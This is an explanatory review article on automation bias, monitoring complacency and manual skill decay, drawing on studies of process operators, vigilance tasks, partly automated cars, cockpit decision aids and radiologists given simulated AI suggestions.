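# Automation bias and the decay of manual skills: how soon people get worse when automation works well

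## What automation bias and skill loss are, and how their onset is measured

Automation does work that people used to do themselves, such as holding an aircraft level, marking a suspicious patch on a scan, or drafting a letter. People usually still watch it and step in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement tends to undermine itself, because people need practice to keep the skills for stepping in, and automation takes that practice away.

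Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how far and when to move a control, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a novice. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when controlling the plant takes more skill than average. Mental skills also suffer without practice, because people recall what they use often and develop a working knowledge of the plant only through use and feedback. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most reliable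 systems might therefore need the most spending on operator training, because their operators would rarely get to practise on the job.

Bainbridge was reasoning about what should happen and did not say when. A stronger claim is that manual skill starts to decline sooner than people expect, and that the decline is faster when the automation is always available. "Manual" here covers any work done without the automation, including mental work. Testing the first part of the claim requires a date for the start of the decline and a record of when people thought it would start. Testing the second requires comparing people with constant access to people with occasional access over the same period. A large loss among constant users would not be enough, since occasional users might have lost just as much.

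### Bias, complacency and decay

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Following the aid's wrong advice is a commission error, as when a spelling checker changes "definately" to "defiantly" and the writer keeps the change. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it, as when a writer who meant "their" leaves "there" in the text because the checker didn't mark it.

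Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. For example, a driver relying on automatic lane-keeping may look down at a message and not notice until looking up that the car has crossed the line. Even motivated people can become complacent in this way. Bainbridge, citing experiments on watching for rare signals, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour.

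Skill decay is a fall in the ability to do a task that a person could once do, caused by lack of use. A driver who has let the car park itself for two years, for example, parks worse in a car without the feature. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reviews experiments in which people did not do the task at all between training and test. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) points out that with automation, people can stop practising one component of a task while they go on doing the rest. A radiologist with an AI assistant still reads scans every day, but no longer practises the part of the search that the software does. The paper suggests that this may make the decay harder to notice than decay from complete disuse. A surgeon whose assisted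 operations keep going well has little reason to wonder how an unassisted one would go.

The same paper distinguishes bias and complacency, which are ways of using an automated system and so end when somebody removes it, from skill loss, which can persist afterwards. *Deskilling*, the usual word in this literature, blurs that distinction because writers apply it to almost any drop in unaided performance. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, links the ideas causally, saying that each decision to hand work to the AI may be sensible, but together these decisions erode the skill. This is plausible, but either problem can occur without the other. A doctor who checks every suggestion carefully still gets less practice at making a diagnosis from scratch, and a pilot who has stopped watching the instruments may still fly well by hand.

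### Four reasons for a poor result without the automation

When a plant's automatic control cuts out and the operator responds badly, the failure can have different causes that look the same from outside but need very different remedies. The operator's attention may have lapsed, so that nobody in the room knew what state the plant was in. The operator may have grown used to being given the right response and made less effort, guessing when they could have worked it out. Their skill may have faded. Or, if they were hired after the plant was automated, they may never have acquired it.

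Advance warning is an easy way to test whether operators perform badly because they don't know the current state of the process or because they have lost skill. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A tester can likewise tell the operator that the automation will go off, allow half an hour to look round, and repeat the test. If performance recovers, the operator still had the manual skill and knowledge.

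To check for reduced effort, an experimenter can pay for correct answers and record how long people work before they give up. Someone who quits early but solves the problems they stay with probably has the skill. This test is less conclusive because payment increases attention as well as effort, and people whose skill has faded find the task harder and so have more reason to quit.

If a deficit remains after people are warned and paid, the next question is whether they could ever do the task. The best evidence is an unaided test from before the automation arrived. This is why *AI as Teammate* treats the loss of an existing skill as the easiest kind of harm to detect, because an earlier assessment showed competence and a later one does not. Where no such record exists, the speed of relearning is a clue. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes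 early researchers who used themselves as subjects. One of them, Swift, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. People in these studies had got worse, but they needed less time to relearn the skill than to learn it. An operator who is competent again after a few sessions therefore probably had the skill before, while one who improves at a beginner's pace probably did not.

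*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term *never-skilling* for when a learner doesn't build an ability because the AI does the mental work that would have developed it. It also describes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the wrong thing from faulty output. A mis-skilled person may perform with full attention, effort and fluency and still be wrong, but the pattern of their mistakes should reveal the problem because it will resemble the software's.

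In experiments on learning, a person can finish behind the others without having lost any skill, because they may only have gained less. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People who asked for help did worse than the others after the AI was removed. Wu and colleagues estimated each person's starting ability separately from the later change, and found that those who had reasoned more on their own during the AI period gained more ability.

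### What each study design can date

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from one design. Researchers train people to a set standard, leave them without practice for a time (the retention interval), and test them again. They usually report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. Say that trainees average 80 points on a flying test with a standard deviation of 10, and that after six months away from the controls they average 75:

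$$d = \frac{75 - 80}{10} = -0.5$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee's score after the break would beat only about 31% of the scores from before it. If the trainees' initial scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same five-point drop would give a *d* of −1. A large *d* can therefore reflect a small fall in points, especially in groups as uniform as licensed pilots. Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found values ranging from −0.01 straight after training to −1.4 after more than a year without using the skill.

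A before-and-after test of this kind can show that a skill declined over an interval, but it gives very little information about when. If a group of trainees shows a change of *d* = −0.6 at three months, the whole decline may have happened in the first week, built up by 0.05 a week for twelve weeks, or begun only in week ten. The result at three months is the same in each case, so it cannot show whether the decline began in the first week.

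Testing the same people every week makes it hard to tell when a skill begins to decline, because each test is also practice. Tatel points out that an early retention test may raise performance on a later one, and that separating the effect of the earlier test from that of elapsed time takes three groups: one tested only at the first date, one only at the second, and one at both. Dating a decline to the week would take a new group for every week tested, and few researchers do this. In the 1998 review, just over half of the results came from gaps of seven days or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The review also sorted results into uneven bands, such as 29 to 90 days, which hide any turning point within them. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review with 1,344 effect sizes, treats time as continuous, which allows a better estimate of the average rate of loss.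 But an average over hundreds of tasks does not show the week in which a particular skill began to decline.

Researchers who record only completion times can also mistake caution for skill loss. In most skilled work, people can choose how much speed to trade for accuracy, so a returning trainee who decides to be careful will be slower but make fewer mistakes.

Studies of complete disuse also leave open how well their results apply to people who use automation daily. Researchers can study those people directly by comparing heavy users with light users. Macnamara and colleagues describe aviation research of this kind, which raised the concern that pilots who spent more time flying with automation performed worse without it. But people partly choose how much automation they use, and less able people may rely on it more. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues shows a way around this problem.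 It varied the cost of asking the AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. If the costs are assigned at random, differences between the cost groups are a fair guide to the effect of easy access. Comparing people who chose to ask with those who didn't gives much weaker evidence, which is why starting ability was estimated separately. A single comparison of heavy and light users also can't show when performance began to fall. Researchers would need dated records of use and repeated unaided tests to see whether performance fell before or after use rose.

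In the third design, experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without the automation, then later test everyone without it. Macnamara and colleagues proposed it as a thought experiment in which learners with an AI assistant do better than the others until the assistant is removed, and then do worse. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a study with a comparison of this kind, using assistants built on large language models. Participants who received feedback meant to help them judge when to hand work over to the AI scored close to a control group that had never had it. Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use the automation, but removing it from everyone at the same time shows its effect after only one length of use. To find when skill starts to decline, the experimenter has to remove the automation from different people at different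 times.

### The skilling effect

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, worked out a trial along those lines and a precise quantity for it to estimate. They had reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they go on using the algorithm. Their measure of what happens to unaided performance is the skilling effect:

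$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Y_{it}(\text{aided before } t,\ \text{unaided at } t) - Y_{it}(\text{never aided})\Big]$$

*N* is the number of people, and *Y* is how well person *i*'s decision number *t* turns out, for instance 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. For *t* = 10, the first term describes a doctor who had help with nine cases and faces the tenth alone, and the second describes the same doctor on the same case after nine without help. Wang and Baiocchi read a negative value as a sign of deskilling and a positive one as a sign of upskilling. The same doctor can't face the tenth case both ways, so the trial estimates the difference by comparing two randomly formed groups, people who lose the algorithm at *t* and people who have not had it up to then.

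A simple before-and-after comparison replaces the second term with something else, namely how people performed unaided at the start. The two quantities differ by whatever would have changed anyway:

$$\text{before-and-after change} = \lambda_t + \text{change that would have happened without the algorithm}$$

The last term can be large. Wang and Baiocchi note that such trends may arise because people gain experience, the mix of cases shifts, or a shortage of resources forces different decisions. For example, doctors might find a certain disease in 30% of patients before an AI tool arrives and, three months later, in 25% of the patients they examine without it, a fall of five percentage points. If the later patients were healthier and the rate would have fallen to 27% even if the tool had never arrived, the skilling effect is −2 points. If the doctors were still improving and would have reached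 33% had it never arrived, the effect is −8 points.

The best-known field study of skill loss in medicine compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after AI came into routine use. The adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth) fell by six percentage points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts critics' objection that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.

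The skilling effect can also mislead, because it can be negative for learners who are improving. Suppose trainees score 50 at the start of a term and 60, unaided, after a term with an AI tutor, while trainees without the tutor reach 70. The before-and-after change is +10 and the skilling effect is −10. Wang and Baiocchi would count this as deskilling, although every trainee got better. Dating the decay of an existing skill therefore requires evidence of both a fall from the person's own earlier level and a shortfall against people who never had the automation.

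The measure also doesn't separate the four causes. It covers only the first decision after the help stops, when a person may still be waiting for a prompt that no longer comes. Wang and Baiocchi's trial allows a check, because people who lose the algorithm stay without it and their next decisions are also recorded. A deficit that is gone by the second or third case looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill, though a little of the recovery could be relearning.

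The design is called a stepped double wedge. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some receive it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. A trial with twelve decision points needs at least 24 people to put one on each schedule, and one person per removal date would provide almost no useful information, so a usable trial would need far more. The design also tests only half of the two-part claim. Every schedule switches the algorithm on or off at most once, so anyone who has it has it for an unbroken run of decisions. To test whether constant availability speeds the loss, a researcher would have to add a group that gets help on, say, every other case, and compare its unaided performance with that of the constantly assisted group after the same number of cases.

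## How attention drifts from a reliable system within minutes

The half-hour limit on watching for rare signals, which Bainbridge cited, comes from research that began in the Second World War. British airborne radar operators were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the longer they watched their screens, the more submarine blips they missed, even though they had trained extensively and had obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory for *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

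Mackworth's test used a pointer that moved round a blank white face like a clock hand, one equal step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports that detection fell steeply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for the rest of the session. People who took the break recovered completely. Others watched while waiting for a telephone call, and they improved sharply when a phone message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. A rest or a phone call can't restore a lost skill, so these watchers must have stopped using an ability they still had.

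People watching for signals start to miss more of them well within half an hour, and the decline levels off at roughly that point. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, reports that detection in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with many kinds of task, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Especially demanding tasks can bring it on within a few minutes. When one experimenter had people watch three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal. But more displays don't always make the decline worse. In experiments with six to 36 sources of signals, people watched for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout.

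A watcher who reports fewer skips may be seeing them less well, or may want to be surer before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using the hit rate *H* (the share of real signals that the watcher reports) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of ordinary events that the watcher reports by mistake):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

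Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The sensitivity *d′*, which is not the effect size *d*, is higher for watchers who are better at telling signals from ordinary events. The criterion *c* is higher for watchers who are more reluctant to report anything. If someone begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. If the same person has 69% hits and 7% false alarms an hour later, *d′* is still 2, but *c* has risen to 0.5. The person can still tell a skip from an ordinary step as well as before, but has become more cautious about reporting one.

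*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline is often of this cautious kind, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, treats the matter as unsettled, partly because people may stop attending some of the time. If someone's mind were elsewhere for a fifth of the session and nothing else changed, their hits would fall from 84% to 67% and their false alarms from 16% to 13%. The formulas would then give a *d′* of about 1.6 and a *c* of about 0.35, which looks like poorer perception and more caution, even though neither changed while the person was watching.

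### Watching gauges while doing something else

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had no automation and, in most versions, no other task, people who supervise automation usually have other work, and the rare signal they need to catch is a failure of the automation itself. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied this situation with a flight simulation on a personal computer. A technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure in detail.

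Participants did two jobs by hand. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A computer did a third job, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges for a pointer that had shifted from its normal position. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. A participant who failed to do so made an omission error.

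Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. Under constant reliability, the computer caught 14 (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. Under variable reliability, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Both conditions therefore left people the same number of faults to catch on average. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

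People caught 82% of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. So people could evidently see the faults, but they missed most of them when they had other tasks and the computer's reliability stayed constant.

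Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, which covers 24 adults, found no reliable difference between the two conditions in the first ten-minute block and a clear one in each of the next 11. The 1993 article likewise dates the difference to about 20 minutes. The detection rate under constant reliability was low and stayed low, while people under variable reliability improved quickly and passed 80% after the fourth block. Both groups had detected most faults while practising by hand. The drop under constant reliability may therefore have come almost as soon as the automation started, and the 20-minute mark may be when the other group had pulled clearly ahead.

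For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring, so people had to catch all 16 faults in each block. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a similar carry-over in experiments without automation, where people who had first watched for frequent signals kept detecting more of them after the rate changed. A habit of attention can evidently last at least 20 minutes after the conditions that produced it end.

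People can monitor automation poorly even when the gauges are in plain view. The gauges had previously been at the edge of the display, so Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved them to the centre and ran the task again with 12 people over two days. The six whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5% still monitored poorly, but the six whose automation varied in reliability did not.

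Four years before the gauge experiment, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and found little. In *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (1989), people watched a simulated radar display for aircraft on conflicting paths. Some had a computer aid that failed twice in two hours, and overall they noticed the conflicts it missed about as well as people without an aid. Participants had only that one job, and Parasuraman and colleagues also found no complacency when people had only the gauges to watch. Together, the experiments suggest that complacency depends on competing work. The finding may therefore not apply to people who only monitor a system, but most people who supervise automation have other work too.

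### When failures are rare

Even the more reliable of the two computers in the gauge experiment failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than most equipment in service. Molloy and Parasuraman tested more realistic conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a session. People were more likely to catch the failure if it came early in the session than late.

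Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand over three sessions while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they caught a single failure of the automation. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the displays were harder to interpret.

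People can miss a larger share of a more reliable system's failures even if they trust it no more, because there are fewer of them to find. In ordinary vigilance experiments, people detect a smaller share of signals, and respond more slowly, when signals are rarer. In the gauge experiment, however, people whose computer left them two faults per block did about as well as those whose computer left them seven, which surprised the experimenters. But the groups were small, and even the more reliable computer was only 87.5% reliable. In a study of 120 people, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that high constant reliability did increase complacency.

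A better computer can bring less improvement than its own record suggests, because the person watching it may catch fewer of the faults it misses. Suppose the computer catches 14 of every 16 faults and the person catches a third of the rest, so that together they catch about 92%. A computer that catches only nine of 16, with a person who catches 82% of the rest, gets the same result. The second person would have to be much more attentive, but that practice would also leave them better prepared if the computer stopped working completely.

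De Waard and colleagues (1999) staged a failure on a simulated automated highway. Twenty people rode in a car that controlled its own speed, at times only a quarter of a second behind the car in front. When the automation failed, they had to take over the speed control to avoid getting uncomfortably close, and only half did. The participants gave the emergency the highest risk rating in the experiment, so some of those who did nothing may have seen the gap closing but expected the car to brake.

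If trust grows while a system works, people should miss its first failure more often than later ones, because the first should make them more watchful. The evidence for this first-failure effect is mixed. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, people with the aid responded more slowly than the others to its first failure but not to its second, as the effect predicts. In the gauge experiment, people under constant reliability kept missing failures for 100 minutes, although the computer had failed from the first block onwards. However, that experiment was a poor test of the effect, because faults that participants missed disappeared after ten seconds with no sign that they had been missed, so those faults couldn't make participants warier.

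### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation for complacency is that busy people give their attention to whatever seems to need it. A drifting target needs constant correction, while gauges monitored by a computer seem to need little attention. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to be worse when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view strengthens each time they meet it in the same way. Automation that behaves differently from one block to the next should keep people from settling on a view.

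Measurements of trust fit this account. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the 2007 article, reports that people trusted the more reliable systems more, and that those who reported more trust monitored worse. People who said they used automation more often also monitored worse. These are correlations, and people who know they monitor poorly might prefer to rely on the machine. But people monitored well when they had only the gauges to watch and no other work to draw their attention away, which also supports the explanation.

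If attention had moved from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel tanks, people under constant reliability should have done those jobs better than people under variable reliability. The 1992 report found that they did not. The joystick and fuel scores may have been too coarse to show a small benefit, or the spare attention may have gone to something else, such as daydreaming.

Where people look only partly explains why they miss faults. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed eye-tracking experiments, and in some of them people missed a fault even though they had looked at the display that showed it. This would explain why moving the gauges to the centre of the screen didn't help. Detection also declines when people monitor for sounds or touches, which they can notice wherever they are looking. A driver can likewise face the road while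 thinking about something else, and a gaze-tracking camera would have trouble detecting that.

Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" itself. In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), Moray argued that somebody who rarely checks a reliable system may be acting sensibly, and that even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. The gauge experiment illustrates the point. A fault was visible for ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every *T* seconds, and always recognised a fault when it was there, would catch this share of the failures:

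$$\text{share caught} = \frac{10}{T} \qquad (T \geq 10)$$

Someone who glances at the system every 12 seconds would catch about 83% of faults, compared with 33% for someone who glances every 30 seconds. With the better computer, a person looking every 30 seconds would make 20 checks in a block and find less than one fault on average. Whether checking more often would be worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much each glance disrupts the other tasks. Moray argues that before calling people complacent, researchers have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people checked less often than that.

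However, sensible checking doesn't explain the gauge results very well. People whose computer missed seven faults per block had much more reason to check than people whose computer missed two, yet they caught no larger a share of those faults. The computer also missed the same number of faults on average in the constant and variable conditions, so someone who knew the failure rates would have had similar reason to check in both. People in the variable condition didn't know the rates and may have checked more because they were unsure, which would be reasonable. Moray's argument is a good reason not to call every missed failure carelessness, but missing a failure leaves people just as unprepared to deal with it when their checking was sensible.

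### A month in partly automated cars

The laboratory sessions lasted at most a few days. To study longer use, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90s to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead and steers to stay in the lane. The driver still has to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. Cameras recorded what drivers did with their hands.

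According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist after a month as they had been at the start. IIHS first reported results for 20 drivers in two models of car, but later corrected errors in the coding of the Volvo video and left out the other model. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues found no such rise with adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver. As the trial went on, disengagement with cruise control alone stayed about level with manual driving or below it.

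*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of Volvo drivers, 29 people in total. Group A was the original ten, so only groups B and C provide new evidence. The percentages below are the share of motorway-type driving during which people were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming themselves or handling objects. The last column gives the hours of Pilot Assist driving that the researchers could analyse in each half of the month.

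| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B. During the first two weeks, these drivers were less distracted with the automation than without it, perhaps because they were still wary of it. By the second two weeks, they were more distracted with it than without it. From the beginning, drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time.

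The evidence for the increase is weaker than the percentages suggest. Group B's figure for weeks 3 and 4 comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, some of whom may have contributed very little. The rise was entirely in eating, grooming and similar activities, while use of electronics fell. Group B's figure amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, so a few long meals could account for most of it. In group A, the odds of distraction rose by a factor of 3.3, but the 95% confidence interval (0.96 to 11.2) includes no change.

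How often drivers let go of the wheel varied even more. IIHS reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the start. In the later analysis of the same ten people, however, 17 is the odds ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in weeks 3 and 4, and the increase from the first half of the month to the second is about tenfold. Group B drivers almost never let go of the wheel in either half.

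"After a month" is also misleading, given the hours in the table. In the first two weeks, group A drivers averaged only about ten minutes each of Pilot Assist driving that the researchers could analyse, and group B drivers about 14. They will have used it at other times too, since the analysis left out slower driving, other roads and poor video. Even so, they may have become less careful after only a short time using the automation, spread over two weeks. Group C drivers had about two hours each in the same period. If distraction rises after the first half-hour or so of use, they would have passed that point within days, and their average for the two weeks would already look high.

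Other differences could also explain group C's results. The carmaker had updated the software twice by then, the researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways, and the training put more emphasis on the system's benefits. Drivers in every group also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and somebody who plans to eat breakfast on the way to work might switch it on for that reason. In that case the automation would not be the only cause of the distraction.

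Carmakers try to prevent inattention by having the car monitor the driver, but drivers can learn to answer its reminders while paying less attention to the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car reminded them when it sensed no force on the steering wheel, and gave stronger warnings if they didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel to avoid a stronger warning. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, doing something else or driving with no hands on the wheel.

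Newer cars use cameras to watch the driver's face, so a nudge of the steering wheel should be less likely to pass for attention. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners with such a system kept it on most or all of the time. Most believed it made them safer drivers, but that belief doesn't show how attentive they were. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's project *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) could measure attention, using recordings of more than 230 drivers of partly automated cars, each recorded for up to 18 months. It will also examine whether people switch the automation on because they already intend to do something else or are getting drowsy.

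These studies measured how soon people's attention drifts, but not how soon they lose a skill. The drivers in the month-long trials took no test of unaided driving, and Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour's rest. The 1992 report includes a separate experiment that did test manual performance. People did three jobs by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. After four rounds, they performed no worse on their return to manual control than a group that had never had the automation. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small loss. Still, a difference in monitoring appeared within ten to twenty minutes in the gauge experiment, while a similar period of automation had no detectable effect on people's ability to do the work themselves.

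## How people come to accept wrong automated advice

The computer in the gauge experiment gave no advice, so people could fail only by missing a fault. Many automated aids do give advice, and people can also fail by following it when it is wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the idea of automation bias to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described it in 1996.

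### Omissions and commissions in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that counted omission and commission errors separately. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid might miss events or give wrong directions, but that the other instruments were always right.

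The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no prompt for six others, and people with the aid missed an average of 41% of those, compared with 3% for people without it. For the remaining six, it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and people followed the recommendation 65% of the time. One person followed none of these six recommendations, and 23% of people followed all of them. The missed events, or omission errors, are stronger evidence that the aid caused errors, because both groups faced the same six events. The study can't make that comparison for commission errors, in which people followed wrong advice, because the group without the aid received no advice.

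On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they didn't overestimate it. They may have followed it because checking every prompt would have taken attention away from the joystick.

People with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published account of the experiment, states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events that the aid failed to announce but not of the session as a whole.

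In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This may be because trained people can check a wrong recommendation but have nothing to check when the system fails to prompt them.

Trained pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected signals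 that had not been there, so their own accounts are a poor guide to what they checked.

### Three routes to a commission error

Someone who follows wrong automated advice may never have looked at the evidence against it. They may also have looked and decided that the aid was more likely to be right, or looked without taking the evidence in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

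Manzey and colleagues studied how people come to accept wrong advice, using a task that recorded what they checked. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, and when something broke, an aid named the fault, such as a leaking valve. Each reading that could confirm or refute the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. Participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis after a single click had not checked enough, but those who opened every relevant reading and still accepted it had either discounted the evidence or not taken it in. The click record alone can't show which.

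Manzey and colleagues review earlier experiments of this kind, in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those participants had not checked it fully. People who did check everything seldom made the error, so insufficient checking was the main reason people accepted the wrong diagnosis in those experiments.

Skipping checks can't be the only reason people accept wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots received wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice didn't fit, but some followed it anyway. They didn't have to open a display to get that evidence, so they must have discounted it or failed to register it. The errors were worse when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the icing. Requiring people to open every reading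 before accepting a diagnosis would help those who skip the checks, but not pilots like these.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

A radiologist can check an AI's suggestion against the mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) itself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

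| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored almost the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have seen that some of its radiologists depended on the suggestions much more than others. Experience partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of those cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a finding look more serious than it was.

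The table exaggerates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct ones, which probably helped. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestion, then correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. Dratsch and colleagues did not test radiologists without suggestions, so the actual size of each effect is unknown.

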